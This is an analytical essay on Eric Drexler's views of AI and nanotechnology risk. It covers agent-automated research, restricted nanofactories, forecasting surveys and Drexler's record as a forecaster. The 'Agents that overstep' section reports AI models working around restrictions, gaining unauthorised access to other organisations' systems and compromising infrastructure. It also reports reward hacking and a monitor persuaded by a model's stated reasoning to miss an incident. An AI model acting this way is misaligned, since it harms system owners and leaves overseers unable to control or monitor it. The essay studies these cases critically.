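The distinction is useful for fixing the problem, but it does not change how serious the problem is. A learned habit of resisting shutdown could do as much damage as an instinct. If customers and competition reliably push companies towards systems with lasting goals, the fact that the companies could in principle choose otherwise does little to reduce the risk. Training may also favour persistence without anyone intending it, because a system stopped halfway through a long task will usually get no credit for finishing it.

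Drexler was more worried about machines that succeed in pleasing people. Social media companies tuned their software to hold users' attention. In his view, the software did what they had selected it to do, and caused addiction and polarisation. More capable AI might weaken people's judgement and independence in the same way, by giving them what they appear to want.

Drexler again proposed dividing the work between people and separate AI systems, now under the name "Structured Agency Architecture". Some systems draw up plans, people choose among them with AI advice, other systems carry out limited tasks, and others check the results. He wrote that this would reduce the risks but not eliminate them. Given that option, he thought building "an AGI" seemed "useless, or worse".

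### Research automated by agents

The best evidence for the theory comes from OpenAI's accounts of its own laboratory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts AI research into six phases, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings, and tracks how much of each phase the company's coding agents do. Use of the agents had grown in every category since January. By mid-August the research staff were getting 3.1 working days of agent effort for each day of human labour. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output.

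OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured the unevenness. The company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only a quarter of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company's view that humans are "still central to AI development".

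This is very close to what Drexler described in 2019. AI is taking over the research one task at a time, some faster than others, and the gains go into the next generation of systems. No machine is redesigning itself in isolation. The figures give weaker support to his view that people will keep making the strategic decisions. Planning may still fall to people only because agents can't yet do it well enough, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If people still choose the direction of research once machines could do so just as well, that will be much better evidence.

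The figures also show that OpenAI's researchers hand most kinds of task to general coding agents, which plan, act, check the result and try again. Drexler did not expect this; he had imagined a wide range of specialised tools. Such agents have become a central tool of the industry's research and a central product that companies sell to the public, with examples including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

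Drexler does not regard this as a defeat for his theory. In the *Framework* essay he wrote that "agentic" workflows organise behaviour around tasks and do not amount to machines pursuing goals of their own. That fairly describes an agent that fixes a program and stops. But if every agent with an assignment counts as a service, no number of agents could be evidence against the theory. Events can test the narrower claim that agents with bounded tasks will stay within those bounds.

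### Agents that overstep

The record of 2026 is mixed on that claim. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from October and earlier in which its model Claude worked around restrictions or acted on real websites when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effect and were much less severe than incidents it had reported in the summer, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

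After examining the more serious incidents, Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly, but found no evidence that they had goals beyond those tasks. Drexler could cite the lack of such evidence in support of his theory. The models did not try to preserve themselves, acquire power for its own sake, or coordinate with one another.

Drexler has argued that a bounded task gives a machine no reason to grab resources or escape control, because its needs are limited. The tasks in these tests were bounded, with one piece of information to find, but the models still did harm while looking for it, so limiting the goal did not limit the means. Drexler also calls for limits on each system's authority and resources, and the intended barrier to the internet had failed in these tests, so the incidents do not refute his full design. They do show how much its safety depends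 on people building barriers correctly every time.

The incidents also bear on Drexler's plan to have AI systems check one another. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the worst incident because the model's stated reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors would have caught it, which supports Drexler's preference for several different checks over a single one.

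Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models. A system tries things, a grader scores the results, and the training process adjusts the system towards higher scores. In a 2019 chapter on the method, Drexler argued that the score is only a tool for adjusting the system and that the system does not seek it. Even if he is right, the training can go wrong. Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended, becomes harder as models advance. The company was also working to fix or remove training environments that encouraged misaligned behaviour.

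This kind of training might even produce a model that aims to please whoever marks its work, against the wishes of the people it is supposed to serve. That tendency would be learned, not an instinct for survival, so it would be consistent with Drexler's view that such traits are contingent. It would also resemble the danger he warned about, of machines that grow too good at pleasing. But reward hacking counts against his assumption that developers are breeding AI for usefulness to people, since training selects for whatever earns a good mark.

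## What Drexler has said about the two risks side by side

Drexler has written at length about the dangers of nanotechnology and of AI, but he has rarely discussed them together. He came closest to doing so in January 2015, when Open Philanthropy interviewed him about atomically precise manufacturing (APM). One of the interviewers was Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the chief executive of Anthropic.

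### The 2015 conversation

The clearest contrast in Open Philanthropy's published interview notes, *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), is that AI had a technical research agenda for safety and atomically precise manufacturing (APM) did not. In its own study of APM, Open Philanthropy gave the AI agendas of the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two non-profits concerned with the risks of AI, as examples.

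Drexler seems to have thought that APM did not need one. He regarded the technology as small-scale chemistry and mechanical devices and saw no risk of large unintended physical consequences from it. Grey goo, with its "organism-like" replicators, had nothing to do with factory machinery. People could use APM to make dangerous products, but only on purpose.

Drexler thought the most effective way to stop them was to build factories that could make only a narrow range of products, and to widen the range carefully over time. One factory might make only solar cells and water filters, for example. Converting it to make weapons would be very difficult, because that would require tools as capable as an unrestricted factory. He thought that ensuring people built only safe factories was "mainly an institutional problem".

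Restricted factories would protect against a thief or a reckless owner, but Drexler conceded that a government could still build an unrestricted one. He thought rules like those for nuclear weapons could probably control access to nanofactories, but that existing policy offered no effective way to stop a country from developing them independently. As in his 2013 report with Pamlin, he recommended that countries develop the technology cooperatively and openly.

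His view of arms control shifted between 2004 and 2015. In their 2004 paper, he and Phoenix concluded that military competition and arms control were the best context for thinking about dangerous systems. In 2015 he still thought arms control was important, but he worried that a discussion centred on it would give governments the wrong idea of the technology. He wanted them to think first about energy, climate, farming, clean water, medicine and computing. If APM could relieve the shortages that countries expected to fight over, preparing for those fights would expose them to needless risk. He now thought that a policy debate mainly about weapons might itself make conflict more likely.

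### How each technology could speed up the other

Drexler also told his interviewers that APM could advance AI by making computing far cheaper. Nanofactories might produce arrays of billions of processors, each a few cubic micrometres in volume and using less than a millionth of a watt. A billion of them would fit into a few cubic millimetres and draw up to a kilowatt, about as much as a toaster. Drexler named cooling as the main limit on large, fast arrays because they would produce so much heat in so small a space.

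He estimated that APM could cut the power needed for a given computation about a millionfold, and he considered this conservative. A job that takes 100 megawatts in a large data centre would then take 100 watts. This would make AI harder to control, because governments can find and regulate a building that uses as much electricity as a town, but not every computer that fits on a desk. Nanotechnology could therefore add to the danger from AI even if nobody used it to make a weapon.

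Nine years later, he described the reverse influence, that of AI on nanotechnology. In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, a newsletter article of 31 March, Drexler (2024) returned to the prediction in his 1981 paper that the ability to design proteins would open a path to molecular machinery. Protein design proved possible but remarkably difficult, and progress disappointed him for 40 years. By 2024, AI had removed the obstacle. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, could predict the shapes of proteins, and generative models could propose new proteins.

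Drexler still expected a long chain of developments after that, spanning several more generations of materials and devices. He thought design would again be the bottleneck and that AI would determine the pace of progress. Better protein design helps with the first step, but it does not resolve Richard Jones's doubt about how anyone would get from soft devices in water to hard, dry machinery. In 2015 Drexler had said he had not written extensively about that transition, but he suggested that engineers could introduce mechanical transport while the devices were still in solution and then gradually reduce the amount of solvent.

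In the 2024 article, Drexler also compared the two technologies when discussing which prospects should shape policy: "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary." His newsletter series is about what he calls "general implementation capacity", people's ability to design, build and adapt complex systems on a large scale. Nanofactories would increase this capacity, but so would better robots, automated research and greater conventional production, with broadly similar implications. A government that took these other advances seriously would already have most of the reasons to rethink its plans, so Drexler did not need to convince it that nanofactories were possible.

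The sentence therefore ranks the technologies by their importance for policy, not by how likely each is to cause a catastrophe. The article covers possible uses of nanotechnology in medicine, spaceflight, carbon capture and computing, but not weapons or accidents. If AI helped someone build the first nanofactory, the drones that factory could make would be as dangerous as the ones Drexler described in 2013.

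Drexler later softened the article slightly. In the original, he told readers they could ignore nanotechnology "for most practical purposes". In the revised version, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he told them they could "largely" set it aside for present purposes, and he added "for now" to his remark that it was not a key argument.

He also kept promoting nanotechnology. In the autumn of 2024 he launched MSEP.one, open-source software for designing atomically precise machines, written by people who had designed games. According to *Drexler's Nanotech Software* (2024), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, he hoped that users would build a library of parts that might be used to design a whole nanofactory. Critics would then have to argue with chemists about how well the design would work, instead of calling it impossible.

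The blogger had been eager to help develop nanotechnology 20 years earlier but was now reluctant, largely because it might make it somewhat easier for machines more competent than people to take control, or for a country with a lead in AI to conquer the others. The blogger thought it safer to wait until the most chaotic period of AI development was over. Drexler's answer, as the post reports it, is that world leaders need to learn what nanotechnology could do before it takes them by surprise. Leaders could learn this without anyone speeding up the technology, but a public library of good designs might both inform them and speed up development.

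### No odds for either danger

Drexler seems never to have published a probability for either catastrophe or a ranking of the two. None of the 40 chapters in his 2019 report is about nanotechnology, but he did compare kinds of AI risk there. He expected failures, abuse and economic disruption to arrive sooner than people thought, and perhaps in more acute forms. He considered the extreme risks relatively avoidable, though they too could arise quickly.

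None of the dozen articles Drexler published in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, between June 2024 and June 2025 is mainly about comparing AI with nanotechnology. They cover subjects such as flawless software, ways for rival states to share information safely, and why no country should bet its future on winning an AI arms race.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler gave a reason for avoiding numbers: "Predictions and odds are for spectators; participants weigh options." His method is to assume a good outcome and work backwards to what it would require. He wrote that he did not know which possibilities would become real, or when. The essay mentions atomically precise manufacturing (APM) only in a footnote, as a longer-term prospect that is physically realistic but "outside current credibility".

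This approach is reasonable for someone trying to widen a government's choices, but it is less useful to a funder with a limited budget. Open Philanthropy was deciding in 2015 whether nanotechnology deserved money that could go to other causes, and that decision required at least a rough idea of the odds.

### Two similar arguments

Drexler's case against the fear of grey goo closely resembles his case against the fear of a power-seeking machine. He does not draw the parallel himself in these works, so the comparison below is an inference. He comes closest in his author's note, where he writes that his current work applies the analytical methods of his earlier work on molecular engineering, but he does not connect the dangers.

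| | Nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What people fear | A replicator that lives off nature | An agent that pursues goals of its own |
| Where he thinks the picture comes from | Living organisms | Animals and people shaped by evolution |
| What he says would work better | A factory that follows outside instructions | Systems that perform limited tasks for people |
| What he worries about more | Weapons and arms races | Misuse, races for dominance, and machines too good at pleasing people |

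The 2015 notes describe the replicators as "organism-like", and Drexler used the same word in his 2025 essay on motives for the drives that he thinks AI lacks by default.

He also offers abundance as a remedy for competition in both cases. In the opening article of *AI Prospects*, he warned against "dangerous strategies that assume win/lose economic competition and offensive military advantage". By then he saw AI as the main source of abundance.

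Drexler's argument assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of a country's resources is worth as much to it as the last. Suppose AI expands the world's resources so much that an equal share would give a country 500 times what it has now, while dominating its rival would give it 900 times. The natural logarithms of 500 and 900 are about 6.2 and 6.8, so dominance adds less than a tenth to the benefit. If a failed attempt at dominance left the country where it started, trying would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 91 per cent. If failure meant destruction, the chance would have to be higher still.

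Drexler argues that no country could justify such confidence, because nobody knows what rivals have developed in secret or how a conflict between AI systems would turn out. But he accepts that abundance does not provide security. A rich country can still fear attack, so he also wants defences strong enough to make attack pointless, and ways for each side to check what the other is doing.

The two cases differ most in whether there is a market for the machine people fear. A free-range replicator produces nothing its builder can sell, whereas customers want autonomous AI and companies already sell it. Drexler acknowledged in 2019 that people would want AI that plans and acts in the world. The incentives he called "remarkably small" were for agents that keep rewriting themselves. But many possible systems fall between one that stops after a single job and one that redesigns itself without limit.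 An AI that runs a business for years is an example, and it may be risky enough to cause concern.

A second difference is how easily a safe machine could become a dangerous one. No fault could turn a nanofactory into a replicator, but Drexler accepts that some situations might bring out the power-seeking behaviour that a language model has learned from people.

Drexler also proposes different safeguards for the two risks. He would limit what a nanofactory can do, but he wants AI systems to be as capable as possible and would limit their authority and resources instead. No one can use a nanofactory to make explosives if it lacks that capability, but a highly capable AI system can still do harm if a barrier around it fails, as happened in some of Anthropic's tests in 2026.

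### Estimates by other people

Drexler gives no figures, so the nearest substitute is a survey from the Oxford institute he later joined. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports guesses by participants at a July 2008 conference on such risks about the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives the median answers for the three disasters relevant here.

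| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| The single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The participants rated nanotechnology weapons a far greater risk than nanotechnology accidents, as Drexler had done since 2004. They thought these weapons were more likely than AI to kill a million people, but that the two were equally likely to cause extinction, and more likely to do so than any other risk on the list. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results cautiously. The survey was informal, many biases could have affected the answers, and the medians leave out blank responses, some of which may have meant zero. The answers also predate all the AI systems that now cause concern.

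In 2022 a researcher with a relevant doctorate, writing for effective altruists, guessed that the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 was 1 to 2 per cent if AI had not transformed the world first, and 4 or 5 per cent without that condition. The higher second figure fits Drexler's view that AI will determine how quickly nanotechnology develops. The chance of a catastrophe from nanotechnology by then must be lower, because the technology would have to exist first. But the researcher thought that if it did arrive within 20 years, before such AI, it would probably have very dramatic effects, good or bad.

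### His record as a forecaster

Critics doubt that anyone should rely on Drexler's judgement about the future of AI, given his record on nanotechnology. They point to 30-year forecasts that seven futurists made in 1995. According to one critic, a later assessment ranked Drexler last. He had expected that by 2026 the world would have built complete molecular assemblers, revived people from frozen storage, uploaded human minds and moved much of its economy beyond the solar system. None of this has happened. The critic complains that Drexler's arguments were highly persuasive but badly wrong.

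His defenders reply that he has almost entirely stopped predicting dates, and that people should read him to learn what is possible. They also credit him with a good forecast in 1986, when he expected a worldwide hypertext system within a decade. Drexler describes his method similarly, saying in a passage that Overcoming Bias quotes that "exploratory engineering" studies "the timeless implications of known physical law" and leaves aside the consequences of human actions at particular times. He had also grown more careful by 2015, when he told Open Philanthropy that nanofactories within a decade were possible but that he did not expect them.

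The defence works well for *Nanosystems*, because a physically possible machine remains possible however late it arrives, so a missed date does not show an error in the calculations. It works less well for his theory of AI, because physics does not determine whether companies will choose limited services over autonomous agents, or whether governments will cooperate instead of racing. His poor forecasts about nanotechnology were also partly about what people would do.
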